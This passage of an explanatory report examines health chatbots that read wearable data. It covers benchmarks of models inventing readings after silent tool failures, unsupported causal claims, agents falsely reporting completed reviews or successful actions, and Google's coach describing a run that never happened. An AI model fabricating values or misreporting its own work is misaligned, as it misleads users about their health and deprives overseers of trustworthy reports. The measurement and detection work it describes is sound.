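Both chatbots relied on the watch's VO2 max estimate. ChatGPT based much of its poor grade on the estimate, even after it had access to the columnist's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, and Claude graded that measurement D+. ChatGPT also put weight on heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which Topol considered too imprecise to be a main factor. The columnist's resting heart rate readings also swung whenever he changed watches, which is a problem for tracking trends in his own data. Neither chatbot suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that his doctor added to his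 next blood test.

The companies replied as follows:

- OpenAI could not reproduce the wide swings. It said that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release.
- Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary, that Claude had no separate version for health, and that it could give only general context for health data.
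- Apple said it had not worked directly with either company. It calls its VO2 max figure an estimate and says it has validated its cardio fitness measures.

OpenAI and Anthropic also said that their products were in early testing and could not replace a doctor or make a diagnosis. The columnist had asked for a crude score, which a doctor might have refused to give. The chatbots could have refused too, just as they declined to estimate when he would die. Topol called the randomness "totally unacceptable" because it could frighten healthy people and reassure sick ones.

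The test involved one man and early versions of both products, so it can't show how often such grades are wrong or how the current versions would perform. A user could repeat it in a few minutes.

### Google's Personal Health Agent

Google's Personal Health Agent, a research system, can compare a user's data with other people's. PHIA, the earlier Google assistant, had two tables, both about the user. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, added a third, which holds percentiles of daily wearable data by gender and age group. They say the new system has no connection to any current or planned product.

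The system has three specialised agents, and a coordinating program selects which should answer. One analyses data, one supplies medical knowledge, and one acts as a health coach. The data agent handles questions such as "How much exercise do I get compared to my age group?" First it writes an analysis plan that specifies the columns, dates and statistics to use and how to handle missing values. Then it writes and runs code to carry out the plan. If the code crashes, the agent gets the error message and tries again.

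For the exercise question, a sound plan would pick a period, check that the person wore the device on enough days, calculate their average, and find the row for their gender and age. It would also have to check that the table covers the same length of time as the average. Monthly averages vary less than single-day values, so a table of single-day values is a poor way to rank a monthly average, and this mistake is possible even with the right table available.

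Heydari and colleagues tested the two stages separately. For the plans, four data scientists helped write a 26-point checklist that covered things such as the time frame, the amount of data and the choice of statistics. Ten data scientists used it to grade 141 plans, and the team developed an LLM judge whose scores agreed closely with the data scientists' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the code, seven data scientists wrote 173 tests based on 25 questions and their plans. The team compared the agent with its underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, working without the agent's structure.

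| Measure | Data agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the analysis plan | 75.6% | 53.7% |
| Checking whether there is enough data | 66.5% | 5.3% |
| Code tests passed on the first attempt | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Errors in handling data | 11.0% | 25.4% |

The agent improved most over Gemini alone at checking whether there was enough data to answer the question, which Gemini alone almost never did. Without this check, a model can apply the right statistical test to too little data, such as four days' worth. Gemini alone already chose statistical tests well (81.3%), and the agent was not significantly better at choosing them. Much of the improvement in checking probably comes from the agent's first stage, which gives the model a summary of the available tables and requires a plan before any code.

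However, the agent was still unreliable. It lost about a third of the points for checking the data, and it passed only 79.0% of the tests even after five attempts at the code. These averages don't show how often a comparison with other people was correct, because they cover many kinds of questions about personal data. Gemini 2.0 is also an old model, and a newer one might do better in both columns.

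The medical agent can also look up population figures. Its tools include web search, a US government database of biomedical research, and Data Commons, which supplies public statistics. On more than 2,000 exam questions in heart disease, hormones, sleep and fitness, it scored 83.6%, versus 81.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro alone. The small gain is unsurprising because these questions mostly test knowledge a strong model already has, and it is weak evidence of how well the agent uses population data.

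A system with access to population data can still make comparisons that users can't trace to a source. In a sample conversation from the paper, the system tells a user that deep sleep made up 12.7% of their sleep, "below the recommended 20-25%", but gives no source for that range.

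## Invented values and trends in the user's own data

A claim about the user's own data needs no comparison group. To say that someone ran five kilometres on Tuesday, a chatbot needs only that person's record for Tuesday. Sometimes a tool returns nothing usable and the model invents a value. At other times the tool returns real readings, but the model adds a trend, cause or diagnosis that those readings can't show. Sentence (b) adds a trend, a rise of 6 beats a minute in the man's resting heart rate over a year.

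### When a tool returns nothing usable

Health readings can go missing in ordinary use. Davies (2026), in *Google Health isn’t showing Fitbit users their daily vitals*, reported in November that skin temperature and heart rate variability had disappeared from the Google Health app, and that Google was looking into it. A chatbot that looks up a missing reading can either report that it is missing or make up a value.

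*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, September 2026) puts models in this position with a benchmark of 1,024 questions across 16 domains, such as bank accounts, flights, device readings and medical results. Each question asks for one exact value that only a tool can supply, such as patient PT-55217's latest haemoglobin result (a measure of the oxygen-carrying protein in blood). The patients and accounts are fictional, so the model can't know the answer from training. The software forces the model to call the tool, which returns an unusable result. If the model tries again, it gets the same result.

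An LLM judge then gives each answer one of four labels. Suppose someone asks for a haemoglobin result and the tool returns "#Zx!!" in its place:

| Label | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The lab system returned an unreadable value, so I can't give you the result." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I'm not allowed to look up blood results." |
| Hedged response | "The result appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be an error." |
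| Fabrication | "Your haemoglobin is 13.8." |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool is meant to look up blood results. Fabrication also includes repeating "#Zx!!" as if it were the result, or reading missing data as zero or "none". The paper counts fabrications and unfaithful refusals together as dishonest, a term that describes the answer and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a short prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It answered 97 of the 688 questions (14.10%) dishonestly, and all but one of these answers were fabrications. The team excluded the other 336 questions because they fell outside the tool's stated purpose, so a model could truthfully refuse them on those grounds.

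The rate depended mostly on whether the tool reported the failure. Each of the eight failure types below covers 86 of the 688 questions.

| What the tool returned | Status it reported | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable text in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
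| A response without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response that broke off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

If a value is missing and the status is "error", the model only has to pass on the message, but if the status is "OK", it has to detect the missing value itself. This seems hardest when something else is in the value's place and easiest when the response is visibly cut off.

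The 14.10% doesn't separate fabrications that are obvious to a patient, such as a haemoglobin result of "REDACTED", from believable invented numbers, so the rate of believable inventions could be well below 14%. In health, the less obvious failures are more worrying. A chatbot could present a cholesterol result from three years ago as the current one, or interpret an empty allergy list as "no allergies" when the clinic had never filled it in.

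The prompt also made some difference. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to 10.17% of the questions. With a more forceful version of the instruction, the rate was 12.06%, lower than with the milder one, so pressure to use the tool's output can't be the whole explanation. With the standard prompts from three software kits for building AI agents, the rates were 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI, although the last two come from a simpler version of the test. The team read the prompts of nine such kits and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

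Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the test on three other models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two OpenAI models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The instruction to rely on the tool raised the fabrication rate in all three, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and the smaller models fabricated more often. All four models date from 2025, and none was the strongest of its time. The failures were also artificial, and each type was equally common, whereas a real health app might produce many empty results and hardly any redacted ones. The 14.10% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current health chatbot invents a reading. The contrast between reported and silent failures is more likely to hold for current chatbots, because it was so large.

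### Making the model state whether retrieval worked

To fix this, the team instructs the model to write one line before the answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model must choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value, and the instruction includes examples such as an empty result or unreadable text. With this addition, dishonest answers fell from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Ninety-two answers improved and one got worse.

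Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a status to report, worked less well. The rate fell to 6.54% when the team added this instruction to the prompt, and to 4.51% when it replaced the instruction about relying on the tool. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the status instruction also lists most of the failures in the benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from the list.

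The status line also helped with the three standard prompts, though it left more dishonest answers there:

| Prompt | Without the status line | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (eight of the 16 domains) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

An app can read the status line automatically and hold back any answer marked FAILED. It should treat an answer with no status line at least as cautiously. When models left the line out, they fabricated between 45.8% and 49.1% of the time, whereas more than 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports. A few answers gave the correct status and then a false reason for the failure, so a correct status line doesn't guarantee that the text below it is true.

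Every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject good data. A health chatbot that rejects good data might not warn someone whose blood pressure is 182/110. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, belongs to the same family as the main model, and the team checked it against one person's labels for 30 answers.

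App developers could also turn silent failures into reported ones before the data reaches the model. For example, the software could check that a heart rate is a number with a recent date and return an error if it isn't. The researchers leave this for future work, but the 0.0% for reported errors suggests it would help.

### Complaints about workouts that never happened

Users of Google Health Coach describe what looks like the same failure. The chatbot costs $10 a month and comments on the sleep, exercise and other data of subscribers who own a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch. Will Sattelberg, a reviewer for the technology site 9to5Google, tried it in May 2026, shortly before its release. The coach correctly described the previous night's sleep and a workout from the day before, but it also described a five-mile run that never happened, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health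 Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026). When Sattelberg objected, the coach said it had made up the run, then suggested that he might have forgotten to record it. In a passage quoted by OSnews, Sattelberg wrote that the run stayed on the app's home screen although his account had no record of it.

Sattelberg's full review, 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker*, gives the distance as six miles and lists more errors. An unexplained 15 minutes of kickboxing appeared in his day and took more than 24 hours to remove. Until he sent a screenshot, the coach also failed to recall a weightlifting session it had already commented on. The tracker recorded his use of a push mower as a bike ride, and the coach kept calling it a ride after he corrected the entry.

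In August, TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* collected more complaints from Reddit and other social media. Users described invented 5am runs and an app that mistook folding laundry for swimming. One user received an analysis of their exercise form, which their tracker cannot measure. Another took their tracker off for a couple of hours, and the app recorded the time as sleep. In September, TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’* added complaints about food logging, including calorie counts that were far too high for eggs and too low for Greek yogurt.

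These are user reports, and outsiders can't tell what went wrong in each case without the coach's tool log or something like the tool receipts that some researchers propose. The model may not have invented everything. Gizmodo reported that when the redesigned app launched, some of its data were wrong or differed between screens, and it mislabelled workouts. If a tracker records laundry as swimming and the coach congratulates the user on a swim, the coach's statement is grounded but false. The run is better evidence of invention because the account contained no record of it. Sattelberg couldn't tell whether the app or the chatbot had added the kickboxing.

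The coach's admission adds little evidence, since a chatbot may agree with a user who accuses it of a mistake whether or not it made one. The coach can also write to the user's record, which is a more practical concern. According to Google's help page, users can ask it to log a meal or change the length of yesterday's run. If the coach saved a workout that didn't happen, later answers could cite the entry as data.

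In August, TechRadar asked Google about the invented workouts, but it had received no reply when it published. Google's public list of fixes for the app, which dates from late May, doesn't include the problem, judging by the items in 9to5Google's *What's left to fix on the Google Health app roadmap*. The completed items include better memory for instructions such as "Forget that I…" and fewer "unnecessary non-answers". Reducing non-answers could make the problem worse if Google isn't careful, because a non-answer is the right response when the data are missing.

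*Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reports that an October update addressed problems with the coach's memory and customisation, but some users were still dissatisfied at the end of November. Users can now hide the coach altogether, and the help page warns that it "can make mistakes".

Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* (October 2025) describes more than 100,000 hours of human evaluation, with accuracy as one of five criteria. People who get accurate summaries have little reason to post about them, so the complaints don't show that this testing failed or how often the coach invents something.

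### Causes and diagnoses that the data cannot show

A model with accurate readings can still attribute them to a cause that nobody measured. For example, people often want to know why they slept badly, but a phone can record only that a student slept four hours, not the reason.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, audited 14,922 explanations of this kind. They picked out 829 unusual days from sleep, activity and mood data in three studies of US college students (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience). A day counted as unusual if the student's sleep, activity or mood was at least one standard deviation below their own recent average. Three models then explained each day using data from that day and the two before it.

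The models explained each unusual day under six conditions, combining two prompts with three amounts of data. The open prompt asked what may have caused the unusual day. The bounded prompt added instructions to keep to the evidence, mention missing data, separate observations from inferences and express uncertainty where the evidence was weak. The smallest dataset covered only activity, sleep and mood. A larger one added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest also included context such as location or academic deadlines.

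The researchers call a claim that goes beyond the data "epistemic overreach". Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups:

- **Causes:** for example, does the explanation name a cause that the data don't support?
- **Missing data:** does it treat a gap as a sign that nothing happened?
- **Confidence:** does it present a guess as established?
- **Timing:** does it put events in the wrong order?
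- **Diagnosis:** does it infer a health problem or a state of mind without enough evidence?

The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by 16. Suppose a model writes, "You slept badly because you were anxious about your essay", and the judge answers "yes" for an unsupported cause, an unsupported state of mind and too much certainty. The score is 3 ÷ 16, or about 0.19. An average of 0.15 means about two and a half problems per explanation, not that 15% of explanations had a problem.

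| Model | StudentLife, open → bounded | GLOBEM, open → bounded | CollegeExperience, open → bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

Unsupported causes were the most common problem. Typically, a model described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. With the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset. The figures were 23% to 26% for confidence and 17% to 22% for diagnosis. There were almost no timing errors.

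More data did not reliably improve scores. With the open prompt, the average score on StudentLife was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. On GLOBEM it fell from 0.164 to 0.125, but most of that drop came from Llama, whose score fell from 0.123 to 0.016. GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the most data than with the least on all three datasets.

Extra data can show what else happened that day without showing what caused the change. Suppose the student who slept four hours had an essay due the next morning. Stress is an obvious explanation if the model can see the deadline, but the phone's data might look the same if the student had finished the essay early and a noisy neighbour had kept them awake. The model would have to ask the student to find out which happened.

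The bounded prompt lowered the average score by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. The reduction was about 60% for GPT-5-nano but only 6% to 18% for Qwen. Llama's score sometimes rose with the bounded prompt when it had more data, though its scores in those cases were so low that the differences mean little. The prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence.

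The researchers think cautious wording alone doesn't remove the problem, because "may suggest stress" still goes too far if nothing in the data points to stress. This standard seems too strict for some uses. The open prompt asked what may have caused the change, and a friend who answered "Were you stressed, or was it noisy?" would be helping. But unlike that question, which gives the user several possibilities to accept or reject, "your data may suggest stress" offers only one and gives the data as its source. A user who can't see the data can't know that they contain nothing about stress.

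All three models were small, so the results may not hold for the much larger models now available. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B have about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest version of GPT-5. Size doesn't predict the scores within this group, since Llama, the smaller of the two models with known sizes, had the lowest scores of all three. A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because the judge didn't assess helpfulness and a model can avoid overreach by explaining very little.

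The scores also depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the researchers rated 100 explanations themselves and agreed on 75 of them about whether there was any overreach. They compared their ratings with each other's but not with the judge's. Their disagreement suggests that the exact scores deserve less weight than the pattern across models and datasets.

### Sentence (b): a change of heart rate or a change of watch?

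"What's my resting heart rate trend in the past year?" is one of the questions that Google's help page suggests for its coach, and sentence (b) is an answer to it. According to the log, the man's old watch gave an average of 58 beats a minute in months 1 to 7, and his new watch gave an average of 64 in months 8 to 12. The subtraction is right. However, the two averages come from different devices, and each device has its own error:

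difference in readings = change in heart rate + difference between the watches' errors

The left side is 6. The log contains nothing that would separate the two terms on the right, so several histories fit equally well:

| How the new watch reads compared with the old one | What happened to his heart rate |
|---|---|
| The same | It rose by 6 |
| 6 beats higher | It did not change |
| 9 beats higher | It fell by 3 |

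Watches can differ in their sensors and in how they define a resting rate, for example whether they count readings from sleep. The *Washington Post* columnist's recorded resting heart rate swung whenever he changed watches. More months of data from the new watch would not show whether his heart rate had actually changed, because averaging reduces random variation but not a constant difference between devices.

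The log therefore shows that the readings differ, but not that the man's heart has changed. The "6" in sentence (b) is grounded because it is calculated from tool output, but the claim that "his resting heart rate has risen" is not. Sentence (d) builds on this error by treating the rise as part of a pattern that doubles his risk.

The chatbot could have learned more by requesting monthly averages. If the old watch showed 58 every month and the new one 64, a jump exactly when the watch changed would point to the watch. If the readings instead climbed by one beat a month, from 55 in month 1 to 66 in month 12, the averages for the two periods would still be 58 and 64, but a constant difference between watches wouldn't explain a climb while he was wearing the same one. His heart rate would probably have risen, by about 11 beats, not 6, so sentence (b) would give the wrong figure even though the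 trend was real.

In this example, the tool named the two watches, so the model could have written, "Your readings averaged 58 on your old watch and 64 on your new one, so I can't tell whether your heart rate has changed." If the tool had returned only the two averages, nothing in the model's input would have indicated that the change of watch might explain the difference. To prevent this mistake, developers have to pass the device's name to the model along with the reading.

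If the man still has the old watch, he could wear both for two weeks and compare their resting rates. If the new one reads 5 beats higher on average, only about 1 beat of the 6-beat difference is left to explain. If he no longer has the old watch, he can count his pulse for a minute while sitting quietly and compare it with the new watch's reading at that moment. That would help him judge whether the new watch's 64 is accurate, but not whether the old watch's 58 was.

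## Checking an answer against what the tools returned

The man's log has only three entries, so anyone with the log and the answer can check every sentence by hand in a few minutes. Longer logs take more work, and several research groups have tried to automate the check.

### The procedure

1. List every number, comparison and source in the answer. Split any sentence that makes more than one claim. Include trends, causes and statements about what the chatbot did, such as "I looked at all your readings".
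2. For each claim, find the tool output it should come from. A reading should come from a query of the person's data, a percentile from a reference dataset, and a statement about a guideline from the guideline's text.
3. Recompute every derived value, such as an average or a difference.
4. Give each claim one of four labels: *returned* (a tool returned it), *correctly derived* (it follows from tool output by a calculation the auditor can repeat), *contradicted* (the log shows something else) or *absent from the log* (nothing there settles it either way).

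In the second step, it helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking at the log, because an auditor who only searches for a number may find it used for something else.

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 540 questions about US company filings. One question asked how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which a filing listed as the holding of just one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Across three current models, 95% to 99% of the numbers passed a check of digits and arithmetic. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% passed the digits and arithmetic check but failed because the number referred to the wrong thing or the model had used the wrong inputs.

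These rates may not apply to health, but the same mix-up is plausible there. A watch can record resting, walking and sleeping heart rates for every day. An auditor should therefore match the measure, unit and dates as well as the digits.

The list should include statements about what the chatbot did, because they are often wrong. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the record of tool calls. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the tool output. Even by this lenient rule, the models missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those runs, the report claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. The files were code, mathematical proofs and planning documents,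 but "I reviewed your blood pressure history" is the same kind of claim.

Models also report success after a tool has failed. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), 22.8% of answers from six models claimed that an unavailable action or task had succeeded. The rate was 0.8% when the instructions required the models to report the evidence in a fixed structure.

### The audit of "How is my heart?"

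Each of the four sentences contains at least two claims:

| Sentence | Claim | Evidence it needs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | His VO2 max is 36 | His watch data | Returned (call 1) |
| | He is in the bottom 20% of men his age | A reference dataset | Absent from the log |
| (b) | The readings differ by 6 beats a minute | His heart rate data | Correctly derived (call 2: 64 − 58) |
| | His resting heart rate has risen | Readings from one watch, or a comparison of the two | Absent from the log |
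| (c) | His blood pressure was 132/84 | His monitor's data | Returned (call 3, one reading) |
| | The guideline calls for medication | The guideline's text and the facts its conditions require | Absent from the log |
| (d) | A 2024 study found a doubled risk | The text of the study | Absent from the log |
| | The result applies to him | The study's text and proof that he has the pattern | Absent from the log |

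All three numbers about his own readings are correct, but none of the claims about what they mean appear in the log. A checker that looked only for wrong numbers would pass the whole answer.

The log contradicts none of the claims. It would have contradicted sentence (b) if that sentence had given a rise of 8 beats, and it would have contradicted the chatbot if it had told the man that he had no blood pressure readings. The claim that his heart rate has risen is the hardest to label because the log contains relevant data, but the change of watch means that the data can't settle the claim.

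### Signed tool receipts

The audit depends on having a true record of the tool calls. The answer itself can't provide one, because a model can write "I searched your records" without having searched anything. In March 2026, Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposed a system called NabaOS that creates a signed receipt for every tool call. It works as follows:

1. The model requests a tool call, and the runtime (the software around the model) carries it out.
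2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output, such as names or dates. The receipt also holds a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing a single character of the data gives a different code.
3. The runtime signs the receipt by combining the ID, the tool's name, both hashes and the time with a secret key.
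4. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's ID, but never the key. It writes the answer and tags each claim with its origin and the receipt that supports it.
5. A program checks the tagged claims against the receipts. The user then sees the answer with trust labels that range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The model can't forge a receipt because nobody can practically calculate a valid signature without the key. If the model refers to a tool call that never happened, the program finds no receipt with that ID.

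Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula in the paper leaves out that number and the extracted facts. A checker could get around this by recalculating both from the stored output, because the signature covers the output's hash.

Basu sorts claims into six classes, adapted from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which studied the sources of knowledge. The examples in this table apply the classes to health:

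| Origin of the claim | Example | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "Your blood pressure was 132/84." | Finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the facts and counts |
| Inference | "Your heart rate has risen." | Checks that the facts behind the inference are in a receipt |
| Comparison | "You are in the bottom 20% for your age." | No procedure listed |
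| External source | "According to the guideline…" | Checks that a tool fetched the source |
| Absence | "You have no readings from May." | Checks that the tool returned no results |
| No evidence | "You are probably stressed." | Flags it as unverifiable |

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. Of the answers, 1,200 contained a planted error and 600 were clean. The system detected 94.2% of fabricated tool references, 91.3% of false reports that nothing was found, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It detected fewer of the inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and the sources the model had never fetched (78.4%). It raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers.

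Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. A typical planted error changed "3 emails" to "5 emails", and Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. The paper's overall detection rate of 91% also calls for some caution, because the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

The check on inferences is weak for health answers because it covers only the facts the inferences start from. In sentence (b), the averages of 58 and 64 are both in the log, so the claim that his heart rate has risen would pass. "Your blood pressure calls for medication" would also pass if the model tagged it as an inference from 132/84. Basu lists reasoning errors among the problems the system does not cover.

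### No procedure for percentiles

Percentiles belong in the comparison class. Basu's overview of the classes lists "Check that comparison is valid" for this class, but the detailed verification steps cover only the other five. None of the six types of planted error was a false comparison either, so the detection rates don't indicate how the system would handle sentence (a).

The result might depend on how the model tagged the claim. If the model tagged "the bottom 20%" as direct tool output, the program would look for that figure in a receipt, not find it, and flag the claim. If the model tagged it as an inference from the VO2 max of 36, the program would find the 36 and let the claim pass.

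To check a percentile, the program would need receipts for both the reference table and the person's value. It could then confirm that the two are comparable and recompute the percentile. If the log contained the 2015 figures from the American FRIEND registry, the program would place a laboratory value of 36 at about the 42nd percentile, which contradicts "the bottom 20%".

### Detectors trained on tool outputs

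Receipts work best for counts and facts that a program can look up. For freer wording, another approach is to train a model to recognise the errors. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, released in October, built a dataset for this with 48,741 examples. It has five classes. Suppose someone asks for their resting heart rate and the number of nights it is based on, and the tool returns 58 and 12:

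| Class | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Your resting heart rate is 58, based on 12 nights." |
| Answer mismatch | "It is 64, based on 12 nights." |
| Overgeneration | "It is 58, based on 12 nights, which is typical of endurance athletes." |
| Missing tool | "It is 58, based on 12 nights. Shall I book you a heart scan?" (The chatbot has no booking tool.) |
| Undergeneration | "It is 58." |

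The team started from an existing collection of conversations in which models use tools, and produced errors in three ways. A language model edited some examples, and a program altered others. Often the edit changed the tool's output but not the answer, so a correct answer no longer matched. For the third set, four small models wrote their own answers to the tool outputs, and LLM judges labelled those answers.

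Edits like these can leave clues unrelated to the evidence. At first, 99% of the "missing tool" examples ended with a sentence that began "Would you like", so a detector could have scored well by looking for that phrase. The team rewrote those endings and also put similar phrases into correct answers. Ten people then reviewed 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the class.

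The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector got credit for finding the incorrect words in an answer only if it marked nearly the same text as the label. Qwen3.5-2B is a small model with about 2 billion parameters.

| Detector | Finding the wrong words | Classifying the answer | Recognising omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 67.8 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
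| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 65.5 | 64.5 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on errors in document-based answers | 44.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on planted tool errors from another collection | 47.3 | 56.0 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 |

The detector in the third row was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of errors in answers that models wrote mainly from documents. It scored 54.8 at finding unsupported additions in ToolHACE but only 22.1 at finding values that contradicted the tool. This is probably because the evidence takes a different form. An invented sentence stands out against a prose document, but tool output is usually a nested list of field names and values, and a wrong answer may differ from it by one digit. The same model scored 57.2 on contradicted values after training on planted tool errors from another collection, which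 fits this explanation.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the datasets mark errors. The RAGTruth detector scored 70.5 on contradicted values when it only had to classify the answer. It often detected an error but marked different words from those in the label.

The 95.4 in the last row is probably too optimistic for real use, because the detector trained on examples made in the same ways as the test examples. Ivanov and colleagues also say that omissions are hard to detect even for their best models, but their table shows this only for detectors without ToolHACE training, not for the one that scored 93.3. If omissions are hard to detect in practice, many errors could be missed, because omissions made up 33% of the errors in the small models' own answers, compared with 14% for contradicted values.

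### Errors that pass the check

A log check compares the answer with the tool output, so it can't find errors in the output itself. If the man's watch underestimates his VO2 max, the 36 still gets the label "returned". In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims labelled "Fully Verified" were correct, and most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned wrong data.

Tool output can also be incomplete without any sign that something is missing. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 scientific resources that AI agents can query, including ClinicalTrials.gov. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or had lost its meaning. Of these, 52 arose in the resource's own software interface and 25 in the code that connected it to the agent. The team had looked for likely faults, so the count isn't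 a failure rate. The man's third call, which requested all his blood pressure readings and returned one, could have the same problem. If his monitor had stored 60 readings and the connection passed on only the latest, the log would look the same.

An answer that uses an unsuitable reference group can also pass the audit. If the log had contained the larger Norwegian dataset, which puts 36 at about the 7th percentile, "the bottom 20%" would be correctly derived, even for an American who is close to average in his own country's registry. The audit confirms the calculation, but someone still has to judge whether the reference group is suitable.

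A calculation can also be correct without answering the question. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a system in which tested code computes every number and each release of data gets a receipt. On a new set of questions answerable from the wearable data, models using the system were right 55% of the time, the same as models that read the whole record.

An audit that starts from the sentences in an answer can't detect harmful omissions, which may be its most serious gap. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 100 real cases that doctors had sent to specialists, along with variations of them. Depending on the system, the advice had potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a necessary test.

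The auditor can find some omissions by working in reverse, going through the tool output and looking for anything important that the answer left out. In the man's log, this would show that the watch had changed and that there was only one blood pressure reading. It wouldn't show that the chatbot should have asked about chest pain, because no tool call concerned chest pain.

### False alarms

A strict log check flags many true statements. If a chatbot without search tells someone that adults need at least seven hours of sleep, the check flags the claim because it isn't in the log. In Basu's test, 71.2% of the claims in the "Ungrounded" category were correct. ToolHACE likewise treats general knowledge as an error if the tool output doesn't contain it.

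Readers can't look up claims about a particular person, so it makes sense to be stricter about those than about general knowledge. But some claims combine the two. "A resting heart rate of 64 is normal" sounds like general knowledge, but it also applies a range to one person's reading.

Automated checkers can also misclassify answers. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a later receipt system that looks for false claims that an action succeeded. On a benchmark of 250 answers, it flagged 10% of the acceptable ones. On 60 new answers from models using live tools, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 acceptable answers (38%). Six of these false alarms involved tool names the system didn't recognise, and the other seven involved honest reports of failed attempts.

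Maxwell accepts this trade-off because a false alarm causes only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt stored data. But when a tool fails in a health chatbot, the right answer is "I tried to get your blood result, but the request failed," and a checker that rejects it could lead the model to invent a value on the retry.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and a checker performs as it did in its test:

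| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS (91% detection, 4% false alarms) | 46 | 38 | 55% |
| Epistemic Guard on live tools (96% detection, 38% false alarms) | 48 | 363 | 12% |

The two systems look for different errors, so this comparison doesn't rank them. Even with a false alarm rate of 4%, almost half of the warnings would be wrong, and people who see many wrong warnings may start to ignore them.

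Developers can reduce false alarms by testing the checker before attributing errors to the model. For *NumTrace*, Zhu and colleagues reviewed a sample of a Claude model's claims that their checking program had rejected, and found 18 kinds of fault in the program. After they fixed these, the share of claims scored as referring to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8% for the same answers, so most of the apparent errors had come from the program.

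### Who can run the check

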